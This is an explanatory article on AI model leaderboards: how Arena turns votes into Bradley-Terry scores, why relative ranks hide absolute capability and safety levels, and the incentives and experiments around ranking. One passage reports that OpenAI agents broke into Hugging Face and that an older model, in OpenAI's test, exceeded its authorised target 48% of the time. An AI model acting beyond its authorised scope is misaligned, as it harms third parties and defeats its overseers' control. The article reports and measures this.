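# Relative Rankings of AI Models: Why They Draw Attention and What They Distort

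## Ranks, scores and absolute measures of AI models

An AI leaderboard is a public table that orders AI models by a score. Most well-known leaderboards cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers quote their rankings when they launch a model, and some news sites report changes in the rankings every week. A ranking compares a model with its rivals, while other tests compare it with a standard that stays the same when rivals improve, such as the work of a competent employee.

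In November 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra received both a rank among other models and a grade against a fixed standard. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmarking company's index, which combines the results of many tests into one number per model. The same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

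The two findings do not conflict. The model would still rank second if every model on the list were far better or far worse, but Epoch's grade would change.

Epoch had run a first round in October, with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which required the models to gather context and use tools. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Eleven tasks from a single research group are a small sample of office work, and the group set the marking scheme itself, so the 65% can't be assumed to hold for accountancy or nursing. But it does measure how well the models did the work, which a rank cannot do.

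### Benchmarks, thresholds and the numbers in between

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 98% on it. A leaderboard sorts models by benchmark scores or by scores from another source, and a model's rank is its position in that order.

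A model's rank can change while the model and its score stay the same. On 16 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Arena leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Meta's Muse Wonder third with 1,511 points. A week later it listed Muse Wonder fourth with the same score, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon had entered above it with 1,513.

The score of 1,511 is relative, so it has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. An absolute measure, such as performance against a human standard, the length of task a model can complete or a failure rate, does not depend on rival models. The article that placed GPT-6.2 Astra second also gives its hallucination rate, which is an absolute measure. Artificial Analysis found that the model tended to guess when it did not know the answer to a factual question, with a hallucination rate of 59%. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2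 Sol, which ranks lower in the index, did slightly better at 55%. A model's level is how capable or safe it is on an absolute measure.

Launch announcements often mix ranks and absolute measures. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is a claim to first place, and later in the announcement reported a failure rate. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and zero failures in one set of scenarios does not mean zero elsewhere. Still, readers can judge whether a failure rate of 0% or 48% is acceptable, whereas "most aligned" could describe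 a model that failed 30% of the time if every rival did worse.

A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which some action becomes compulsory, such as adding safeguards before release. OpenAI lists its thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, 李 (2026) reported on launch day that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A threshold applies regardless of how many other models have passed it, so a tenth-place model that can carry out a dangerous attack needs the same safeguards as the leader.

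Benchmark percentages are harder to classify as relative or absolute. A model's 98% does not depend on how any other model answered, but benchmark builders choose the difficulty, and Hong and colleagues point out that they often calibrate it to past models rather than to people. A test that every leading model passes no longer separates them, so leaderboards drop it. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its index because models had saturated it. The company added two harder tests and gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private. By mid-November it was using version 5 of the index. A score of 60 therefore reflects different achievements in different versions, and readers can safely use the index mostly to compare models on the same day.

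Even on the same day, the order of models depends on the measure used. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they called it bad at software engineering. On Arena's main table of 22 November, no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. Arena lists a new model only after it receives a certain number of votes, which may explain why GPT-6.2 Astra was missing from the top fifteen, but not why OpenAI's earlier models were.

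### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena is the clearest example of a purely relative score. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company that was called LMArena for a time. As updated on 22 November, its text table, headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a prompt on any subject, and the site displays two models' answers side by side without names. The names appear only after the user votes for the better answer, and the site then draws a new pair. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Some of the anonymous models are private variants, unreleased versions that developers test under code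 names.

From the votes Arena estimates one number per model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The method assumes that each model has a single strength, and that the strengths of two models settle how often one beats the other. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, give the formula, where a and b are the strengths of models A and B:

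P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A computer then finds the strengths that would make the actual votes most probable. This lets Arena rank models that have rarely been compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so the method multiplies them and predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, a win rate of 69%. The prediction relies on the assumption that each model has a single strength. A model that excels at code but writes dull poetry has different strengths at different tasks, so its score depends on what users happen to ask.

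Many people call the results "Elo scores", after the rating system in chess. Arena did use Elo until December 2023. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits players whose skill rises and falls. AI models do not change between releases, as Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student who studied ranking methods, remarks in University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The Bradley-Terry model counts an old vote the same as a new one. Arena kept the look of chess ratings all the same: it multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1,000. With the strengths written as powers of ten, the formula for two published scores A and B becomes:

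P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

IT之家 reported that in early September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the table with 1,507 points, followed by a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505. For a two-point gap, the formula gives the leader an expected share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 0.503, or about 503 of every 1,000 votes between the two models. Tenth place had 1,492 points, only 15 behind first. The November table is a little more spread out at the top, but Arena (2026) showed first place leading by one point among votes on software prompts alone.

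| Gap in points | Where it occurred in 2026 | Predicted win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second, software prompts, 22 November | 50.1% |
| 2 | First and second, early September | 50.3% |
| 7 | First and second, 22 November | 51.0% |
| 15 | First and tenth, early September | 52.2% |
| 26 | First and tenth, 22 November | 53.7% |
| 100 | Slightly more than the distance from first place to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 22 November | 64.0% |
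| 222 | First place and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, 22 November | 78.2% |

The last row deserves a second look. Granite 4.1 8B is small enough to run on a good home computer, and the formula still expects users to prefer its answer to that of the top model more than one time in five. Part of the reason must be that many everyday prompts are easy, so that both answers will do. (Arena also adjusts for the style of answers in an extended version of the method. Where it does so, the win rates apply to two answers alike in style.)

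Arena ranks models without ties, so the top two models are listed as first and second whether the lead is one point or a hundred. It now also shows a rank interval beside each position, which is the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty in the votes.

### Why votes cannot show that a model is good enough

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, B − A, so adding the same constant to every model's score leaves all predicted win rates unchanged.

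On 22 November the two leaders, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had Arena scores of 1,527 and 1,520, which means that the leader should win 51.0% of votes against the runner-up. Subtracting 1,500 from every score in the table, or adding 10,000, would leave that prediction unchanged, so no number of further votes could distinguish between these versions of the table. The 1,000 that Arena adds to its scores is a convention of the same sort, and Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". The worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, was fitted to a public sample of votes and gave its best model 1,124 points. The 403-point difference between that score and November's 1,527 cannot be read as progress, because two separate calculations need not have the same zero point.

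The votes determine how far apart the models' scores are, but not how good or safe the models are as a group. A vote records only which answer the user preferred, so choosing an excellent answer over a good one counts exactly as much as choosing a dangerously wrong answer over a slightly worse one. If every model became equally more capable, or equally more willing to help with a crime, and users' choices between them stayed the same, the scores would not change. A hospital therefore cannot use the table to judge whether the leading model is good enough to summarise patient notes, nor can a regulator use it to judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

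Arena partly solves this problem by keeping old models on its list, including the GPT-4 of March 2023, in 307th place. Someone who knows from evidence other than the votes what that model could and could not do can use it as a reference point. A large gap above it is then evidence of improvement, at least in how much people like the answers. This helps less with safety, since a user comparing two pleasant answers has little occasion to find out what either model would do with a dangerous request.

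### The claim about attention

Arena's operators are open about all of this, and so are some of the journalists who report on them. IT之家 notes in each of its weekly reports that the table reflects users' subjective preference and does not test absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. But its headline of 23 November announced that Gemini 4 Neon had entered in third place.

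That contrast illustrates a wider claim that limited attention makes officials, journalists and the public favour ranks over absolute measures, and that this does harm. Limited attention means that people can process only part of the information available to them, so they either choose a part or are led to one. The claim has three parts, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

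One claim is that ranks attract attention, meaning that people notice, remember, repeat or act on a model's position more than its absolute level. A headline is only an anecdote, so testing this claim requires counts of what reporters and officials cite, and some evidence of what readers take away.

Limited attention may not be the main reason ranks draw interest. Ranks may be common because they are cheap to produce, as votes from volunteers cost less than weeks of grading by Epoch's staff. They may also be what people want. Someone choosing between two chatbots at the same price only needs to know which is better, and a defence ministry may care more about how it compares with a rival state than about any fixed standard. If explanations like these account for most of the interest in ranks, presenting absolute results more simply would change little.

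The remaining claim is that attention to rank distorts decisions. Developers might work on gaining places instead of improving reliability or safety. Officials might mistake a two-point lead for a large one, or overlook that a model had crossed a threshold because it was not in first place. Showing such a distortion requires evidence that people would have made different and better decisions if they had seen the models' absolute level of performance. Ranks may often lose less information than their critics suppose. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in the Artificial Analysis index, and it was also the only model ahead of it in accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. A reader who knew only the overall ranks would have guessed correctly which of the two gets more facts right, but would not have learned that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

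## Theory: why limited attention favours ranks, and what competing for rank rewards

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from his essay, including the line that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is short of lettuce because the rabbits eat it. He also argued that an office or computer that reports to a manager saves the manager's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

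Leaderboards easily pass that test. Arena's text table condenses millions of votes into one line per model, and a reader who only wants to know the leader can stop after the first line. But Simon's rule is about the quantity of information, so it does not help an organisation decide what to leave out. A leaderboard of relative scores leaves out how well each model performs in absolute terms.

### Rational inattention

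Economists later built a theory of choice, rational inattention, on a similar idea. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity. He took the idea of capacity from the engineer Claude Shannon, who measured information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a later paper, Sims wrote that this assumption explains why people react slowly to outside information of all kinds, since they can't attend to everything available to them.

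The inattention is rational because people choose where to direct their limited attention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) put this choice at the centre of the theory in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*. In lecture slides, Stevens (2022) describes people as weighing what they are trying to achieve against the effort of knowing something more precisely.

Ranks take little information to learn. If two models are equally likely to be the better one, learning which is better takes one bit. Placing one model in one of eight equally likely bands of ability takes three bits, and placing both takes six. But rational inattention also implies that people should learn the fact that takes more bits when their decision depends on it. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose facts according to the decisions they have to make, not that they will prefer ranks in general.

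### An official who can absorb one fact

Suppose an official must decide which of two models, A and B, to buy and whether either needs extra safeguards, but can absorb only one fact about them. Each model has a level between 0 and 100 on some capability that is useful but becomes dangerous above 50. Before learning that fact, the official thinks every level is equally likely for each model.

The official can use a ranking to choose which model to buy, but it doesn't help with the decision about safeguards. Before the official hears anything, the chance that at least one model is above 50 is 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. Learning that A ranks above B leaves the chance at 75%, because A is just as likely to be the better of two weak models as the better of two strong ones. If both models gain 20 points over the next year, the official will hear the same ranking again, even if both have risen above 50.

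| The one fact the official hears | Right about which to buy | Right about whether either needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75%, by always answering yes |
| A ranks above B | 100% | 75% |
| The level of A | 75% | 75% |
| The higher of the two levels, without the model's name | 50% | 100% |

The third row is like a launch announcement that reports one model's result and leaves out its rivals. It shows whether A needs safeguards, but it is only a fair guide to the purchase and no better than guessing about the pair. The official needs the rank and the higher level to get both decisions right.

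The percentages depend on the assumption that the levels are independent, but two models released in the same year are probably more alike than that. Even without that assumption, the rank is useless for the second question whenever the official has no earlier reason to think one of the two models is stronger.

A ranking is enough for someone who has already decided to take one of the listed models, or who knows that all of them are good enough, but not for a buyer who might take none of them. A buyer offered the top model at twice the price of the second also needs to know how much better it is.

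### Why a number is hard to judge alone

People often don't know what to make of a level when they hear one, though the example assumes that an official will. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) proposed the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation but easy to judge beside a second case.

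They asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate an applicant called Jane, who had taken an unfamiliar foreign exam. Each student saw one score for Jane. Some knew nothing else about the exam except that higher scores were better, some also knew the average, and some knew the best and worst scores instead. The students rated her potential from 0 to 10, with these average results:

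| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

In the first row the differences are too small to be statistically reliable, and the best and worst possible candidates made roughly the same impression. Students who knew the average rated high scores differently from low ones but made little distinction within each half. Only those who knew the range gave each score a clearly different rating.

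Poor evaluability can also reverse a choice. Hsee (1996) asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. People who saw two together offered more for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for the one with 10,000 entries and no damage. People who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller, undamaged one. A torn cover is easy to judge, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. In a similar study of CD players, the reversal disappeared when students learnt the range of sound-distortion figures on the market.

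GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is a number of this sort, and readers can compare it with the 55% of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. This is a good reason to expect people to want comparisons, but a weaker reason to expect them to want ranks, because "second" and "third" hide the small gap that the percentages show. The comparison doesn't have to be with a rival model. In the admissions study an average or a range was enough, and a human standard like Epoch's might be enough for AI.

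The students judged imaginary cases on unfamiliar scales, with nothing at stake. An official who reads safety test results every week develops a sense of the usual range and may find levels easy to judge. Later experiments examine the separate question of how readers handle ranks shown beside other information.

Extended to the press, Hsee and colleagues' idea suggests why a change of rank is news and a level seldom is. Everyone understands a move from second place to first without background. It happens on a particular day and has a well-known winner and loser. A level tends to rise gradually, and the reporter has to explain the scale each time. The exception is crossing a threshold, which also happens on a particular day. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, for example, made launch-day news. The order changes more often when the top scores are close together, so news about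 rank is most common when the differences behind it are smallest.

### A contest for votes

If customers and journalists look at how models compare, developers have a reason to compete on that comparison. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses this as a contest in which each developer decides how much to invest. Investment produces capability at a rate that can differ between developers. A developer's payoff is its win rate (its expected share of votes in head-to-head comparisons with rivals) minus the cost of its investment. The win rate stands for a company's competitive position, and the paper does not claim that companies literally set out to maximise an Arena score.

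The simplest case has two equally able developers and one capability. Let an investment of x produce a capability of log(1+x), so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and let it cost x/18. Raman and colleagues use these functions in one of their own examples, with two capabilities. When the Bradley-Terry formula supplies the win rate, the logarithms cancel and the first developer's payoff is:

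(1 + x₁) / ((1 + x₁) + (1 + x₂)) − x₁/18

Each developer invests until the next unit costs as much as the votes it brings in are worth. When the two developers are equally capable, a small gain in capability raises the win rate by a quarter of that gain. Each additional unit of investment raises capability by about 1/(1+x), where x is the amount already invested. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives ¼ × 1/(1+x) = 1/18, so 1+x is 4.5 and each developer invests 3.5.

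That costs each of them 3.5/18, or 0.194. Each wins half the votes, exactly as it would have if both had invested nothing, and ends with a payoff of 0.306 where it could have had 0.5. Neither can safely hold back, as the first developer's payoffs show:

| First developer's choice | Rival invests nothing | Rival invests 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest nothing | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| Invest 3.5 | 0.624 | 0.306 |

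Investing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts sensibly but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

Users benefit from the race, however. Both models have risen in capability from 0 to about 1.5, so either would win 82% of votes against a model with no investment behind it, a lead of about 261 points on Arena's scale. A table listing only the two current models would not show this gain, because they were tied both before and after the race. A contest that looks wasteful for developers can therefore be a large gain for everyone else, and anyone who thinks competition over relative position is harmful has to show some harm other than this waste.

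### Effort that wins no votes

One possible distortion is that developers neglect work that voters never notice. Suppose the developers can also spend money on checking whether their models would help with a cyberattack, at the same price of 1/18 per unit. Users comparing two recipes or two cover letters can't see the difference, so the checks change no votes. Buying one unit lowers a developer's payoff from 0.306 to 0.250, so its best choice in this game is to buy none, however much the public would benefit.

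Giving safety a small weight in the score might not change that. Raman and colleagues allow several capabilities, each with a weight in the overall win rate, and point out that raising a weight makes improvement in that capability more valuable. With the costs used here, though, the first unit of investment in a capability is worthwhile only if the capability's weight times ¼ is more than 1/18, which means a weight above 22%. A safety category that counted for a fifth of the total would therefore attract no investment. The 22% figure is specific to this example, but there would still be a threshold in any version where the first unit of effort has a real cost and a limited return.

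Companies do spend money on safety because of laws, questions from corporate customers, fear of scandal and the convictions of their staff, all of which the game leaves out. Some safety work may also win votes, if users can tell that one chatbot makes fewer things up. The game covers only the incentive that comes from competing for votes. That incentive is zero for safety work users don't notice, and would be negative for any safeguard that led a model to refuse requests its users wanted answered.

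### Whether rivals end up alike

A second possible harm is that a shared scoreboard makes every model the same, though theory gives more than one answer about whether it does. Raman and colleagues prove that if all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, and a condition on diminishing returns holds, there is a stable outcome in which they all build models with identical strengths. The simple case above meets that condition. Developers who are nearly alike end up nearly alike, provided small differences between them do not cause large swings in what they invest.

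Developers with different talents can specialise in different capabilities. In one example with two equally weighted capabilities, the first developer is four times as productive in one and the second is four times as productive in the other. Each invests one unit in its strong capability and nothing in its weak one, because the first unit invested there would win votes worth only half the investment. Each still wins half the votes overall. Two equally talented developers facing the same weights would also tie, but each would invest 2.5 units, 1.25 in each capability.

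But differing talents do not guarantee different models. In another example, two developers have very different production methods, and the second capability carries 65% of the weight in the score. The developers invest in different things but still produce almost exactly the same mix of strengths, because the scoring draws both towards the more heavily weighted capability.

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, are more pessimistic about win rates. In their version, users choose a model separately for each task and sometimes pick the worse answer. A new developer has a fixed total of quality to divide among tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, and the existing model gives a value of 5 on each. A newcomer with a total of 12 wins 73% of choices if it offers 6 on both tasks. If it puts all 12 into one task, it wins almost every time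 on that task and loses almost every time on the other, for an average of about 50%. Win rate therefore rewards spreading quality across tasks.

Users would prefer the specialist. On the paper's assumptions, they receive a total value of about 11.5 if the newcomer spreads its effort and about 17.0 if it specialises, because the existing model already handles the other task. Donahue and Raghavan suggest a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. The newcomer would then score 8.8 for spreading its effort and 12.0 for specialising. This adds an absolute measure to a relative one, and it requires users to rate how good an answer is as well as say which they prefer. The result also depends on the newcomer's strength. If its total is 8 instead of 12, specialising wins more votes than spreading evenly.

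Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's published scores from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From the scores of each developer's best model, they subtracted the model's overall strength and each category's general difficulty, which leaves a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses.

They found no single profile that all developers share, though some developers cluster together. Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are stronger at following instructions. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. Coin flips would almost never produce that many, but a developer's best model can stay the same from one quarter to the next, which makes long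 runs more likely. The profiles also became less pronounced later in the period, so the concern about sameness remains.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across 106 changes of flagship model by 12 developers, each extra 10 points of gap to the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Part of that could be luck, because a model with an unluckily low score will tend to score higher next time. Splitting 116,257 votes in half at random and comparing the halves showed that chance alone produces about 1 point of apparent improvement per 10 points of gap, so most of the pattern is real.

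Meanwhile, the score gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. Usage also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It was divided among 2.7 times as many developers in August 2026 as in January 2025, by a measure that gives more weight to heavily used developers.

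These patterns are reassuring for anyone who feared that leaderboards would leave users with one dominant model or many near-identical ones, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of leaderboards. Raman and colleagues say their data do not show that evaluation caused any of the patterns, and companies have many other reasons to fix their weak points. The crowding may also come partly from easy prompts, on which voters can't tell good models apart. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and software automatically chooses the model for some of its requests.

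### When the reward is for the place itself

In all these calculations, a slightly better model earns slightly more. Raman and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately and call it a simplification, because rewarding rank would change whether a stable outcome exists. A two-point lead on Arena makes almost no difference to a model's win rate, but it can decide which of two models a headline ranks first. So the less attention readers pay to anything beyond the order, the more a developer gains from a tiny lead.

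The paper gives an example in which no pair of investment choices by two developers is stable. It assumes that capability rises in proportion to investment and that the comparison is so sharp that a small advantage wins nearly every vote. If the developers are level, each will want to invest slightly more than the other. If one invests and the other has given up, the one that gave up does better by investing twice as much as its rival.

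In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) assume that each developer receives a reward that depends only on its rank, minus the cost of its effort. Effort here raises a model's score on one benchmark without improving its general quality, whereas investment in the contest for votes made a model more capable. A developer might, for instance, train its model on practice questions in the benchmark's format. Developers know the true quality of each other's models, but the people who run the benchmark do not.

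Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it. For example, a test score may track general ability well as long as nobody prepares for that specific test.

Chen and colleagues find that if the competition settles, nobody tunes for the benchmark and the order matches true quality. The last-placed developer gains nothing from effort that does not lift it a place, so it stops. The developer above it then has nobody to fend off and stops too, and so on up to first place. The competition can settle this way only if, for every neighbouring pair, overtaking takes effort worth at least as much as the extra reward for the higher place. If one developer can overtake with less effort than that, it will, and there is no stable outcome. The expected failure is endless tuning for small advantages,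 which Chen and colleagues regard as a greater danger than a ranking that settles in the wrong order.

Their summary states that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, but the theorem applies only where overtaking takes little effort compared with the reward. That seems likely when the leading models score close together, and the paper mentions both worn-out tests on which they all do well and very hard ones on which they all do badly.

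Benchmark operators do not control how much the reward changes from one rank to the next, because rewards such as users and visibility come from elsewhere. Where readers direct their attention therefore helps determine how hard developers tune. If only first place counts, the pressure to tune is all at the top. If readers look at a top ten, it is greatest around tenth and eleventh place. If the reward declines gently from place to place, there is little pressure anywhere.

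Chen and colleagues tested how little extra training a model needs to overtake another. They trained five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 further on Winogrande, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to. At the start, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of the models. They then applied a remedy from earlier research, tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same short round of extra training before scoring it. After every model had received 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed 384,668 more to move up a place, because each additional step brings less improvement.

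The 18 and the 384,668 are both estimates from fitted curves, and the larger one is far beyond the 3,000 steps that the authors ran. They used model size as a stand-in for true quality within a single family of models, a tidy setup that doesn't much resemble competition between companies. Evaluators would also need to be able to train every model on the list. The authors warn that the practice costs money and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can do in general from how quickly it adapts.

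Developers can also gain a place without building a better model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard built from many tests as an election, with the models as candidates and the tests as voters. It studies whether a developer with a limited budget can put a model on top by training it on a well-chosen subset of the tests. Another way is to enter several models. Suppose a developer and its rival each enter one model of equal quality, and chance in the votes decides which comes first. The developer then leads half the time. If it enters two equally good models whose errors are independent, it leads two times in three.

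*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines the incentive to enter extra models and a correction for it. Developers rank their own models, and the site caps each model's score at that of the model its developer ranked above it. The incentive to enter extra models shrinks as votes accumulate and chance plays a smaller part. But if a developer's best model has an unlucky run, its low score also caps the second-best model's score. A developer with no chance of winning the overall ranking may therefore do better by misreporting its order to protect its chances in a narrower one. Audits are needed to establish what companies have actually done on Arena.

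### Predictions that evidence can check

Readers might use a ranking because it contains information, because it saves them work, or because the names at the top become familiar. *Quality Disclosure, Limited Attention and the Availability Heuristic* (Qian, 2012) separates these explanations using the American college rankings in *U.S. News and World Report*. The magazine lists colleges in rows, each with a quality score and a rank, and tied colleges share a rank but occupy different rows. If applicants want information, applications should follow the score. If they have limited attention, applications should change with the rank even when the score and row stay the same. If familiarity influences them, the row should matter. Similarly, a reader using the information in Arena's scores would not think less of Muse Wonder if it dropped a place with its score unchanged.

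The evaluability hypothesis predicts that readers will use a model's absolute score much more if they see it with an average, a range or a human standard. If they still prefer the rank when given that context, the difficulty of judging numbers is not the main reason for their preference.

The theory of rational inattention predicts that buyers will look for ranks, while people responsible for safeguards will look for levels and thresholds. If safety officials rely on ranks instead, the theory may be wrong about them, they may really be asking a comparative question, or ranks may be the only available information they have time to use.

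The formal work implies that developers will tune most heavily where a small gain changes a model's rank and the next rank up is worth much more. It also implies that they will submit extra entries most often where votes are few. When a leaderboard adds a new category, models should start to improve faster in it than in abilities that no leaderboard covers. If they improve just as fast in both, rankings influence development less than their critics suppose, and the race to build better models would probably look much the same without rankings.

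## Experiments on how people read ranks

Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how people read ranks by asking them to choose among restaurants, job candidates, gyms and pens. Researchers can separate the effect of a rank from the effect of the facts behind it by giving two groups the same facts and showing the rank to only one.

### Adding a rank to ratings

Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick showed participants six restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021), a press release from the American Psychological Association, describes the test as one of seven studies with more than 3,600 online participants in all. One group saw each restaurant's ratings out of five for food, service and overall quality. Another group saw the same ratings plus the restaurants' order by overall rating. In the first group, 30% chose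 the restaurant with the best overall rating, compared with 42% in the second. Participants knew that the order came from the overall ratings, so it gave them no new information.

Choosing that restaurant could be reasonable, but the runner-up had the best food, so someone who cared mostly about food had good reason to prefer it. Chun and Larrick found that participants spent more time reading about the top-ranked option, learned its strengths, and tended to overlook those of the others. Participants may also have inferred from the order that the overall rating was the one that mattered, since nobody ranked the restaurants by food. The reading times are the best evidence that attention also influenced their choices.

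The top item kept its advantage when the labels ran from #3 to #8, so the effect did not depend on the label "first". The top entry on a leaderboard filtered to show only small models would probably get the same advantage, whatever its rank in the full table.

Chun and Larrick also found the effect for gyms, a drain cleaner and hiring decisions. They then examined 70 years of sports journalists' votes for the best basketball players of the season. Players who led the league in points, assists or rebounds were more likely to be elected than players with a similar overall record who led in no category. The voters were experts, but the ranks were not assigned at random, and league leaders may also have been more famous.

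Ordered lists can help readers. In *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making*, a survey experiment in China's Yunnan province, people understood and used information about health providers' performance less well when it was in no particular order. American research on health plans also found that ordering by performance helped, though a Dutch study found that alphabetical order worked better. Chun and Larrick report that rank labels have an effect separate from that of sorting. A table might therefore keep much of the benefit of sorting without numbering its rows.

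### When rank and quality disagree

The restaurant ratings and ranks agreed about which restaurant was best overall. Leclerc, Hsee and Nunes (2005), in *Narrow Focusing*, made a rank and an absolute measure point in opposite directions. They asked 175 students to imagine receiving a music dictionary as a gift. Four publishers each sold 12 such dictionaries. One dictionary had 76,000 entries and was the second most comprehensive from its publisher. Another had 78,000 entries but came eleventh in its own publisher's range. The students rated how happy they would be with the gift, from 1 to 7:

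| What the students saw | 76,000 entries, second of 12 | 78,000 entries, eleventh of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary and its own publisher's range | 6.11 | 3.96 |
| One dictionary and all four publishers' ranges | 4.95 | 4.34 |
| Both dictionaries and all four ranges | 5.00 | 5.54 |

As the evaluability hypothesis predicts, the number of entries counted for more once people could compare it with others. Seeing all 48 dictionaries cut the advantage of the higher-ranked one from 2.15 points to 0.61. Most of the preference for rank in this experiment therefore came from the difficulty of judging a number with nothing to compare it with. Leclerc and colleagues attribute the rest to a habit of judging a thing within its nearest group even when wider information is available. The students preferred the dictionary with more entries only when they had to judge the two together.

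The same habit would make a model that ranks high in a weak category look better than it is. A reader may be more impressed by second place among small models than by eleventh place among the largest models, even if the eleventh-placed model does better on every test.

### Second of eight or fourth of sixteen

How people judge a rank also depends on the length of the list. In *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026) asked people whether they would rather hire someone ranked third of 12 employees or sixth of 24. Both are a quarter of the way down their lists, but participants preferred the person ranked third. The paper covers eight preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 people. According to Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?*, managers with hiring experience showed the same preference, even when they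 compared the two candidates side by side. In a laboratory test, people chose between identical black pens, and most took the one described as second of eight over the one described as fourth of sixteen. Bocconi University gives the direction of these results but no percentages, so it is hard to judge how strong the preference is.

Barnea and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a position mainly by its distance from first place. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* gives the example of two employees, one ranked sixth of 24 and the other third of 12. The first has beaten 18 colleagues and the second nine, but people mostly notice the five or two who did better.

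A slight preference for the shorter list can be reasonable. If both lists are random samples from the same population, the item in place k on a list of n should be better, on average, than this share of the population:

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

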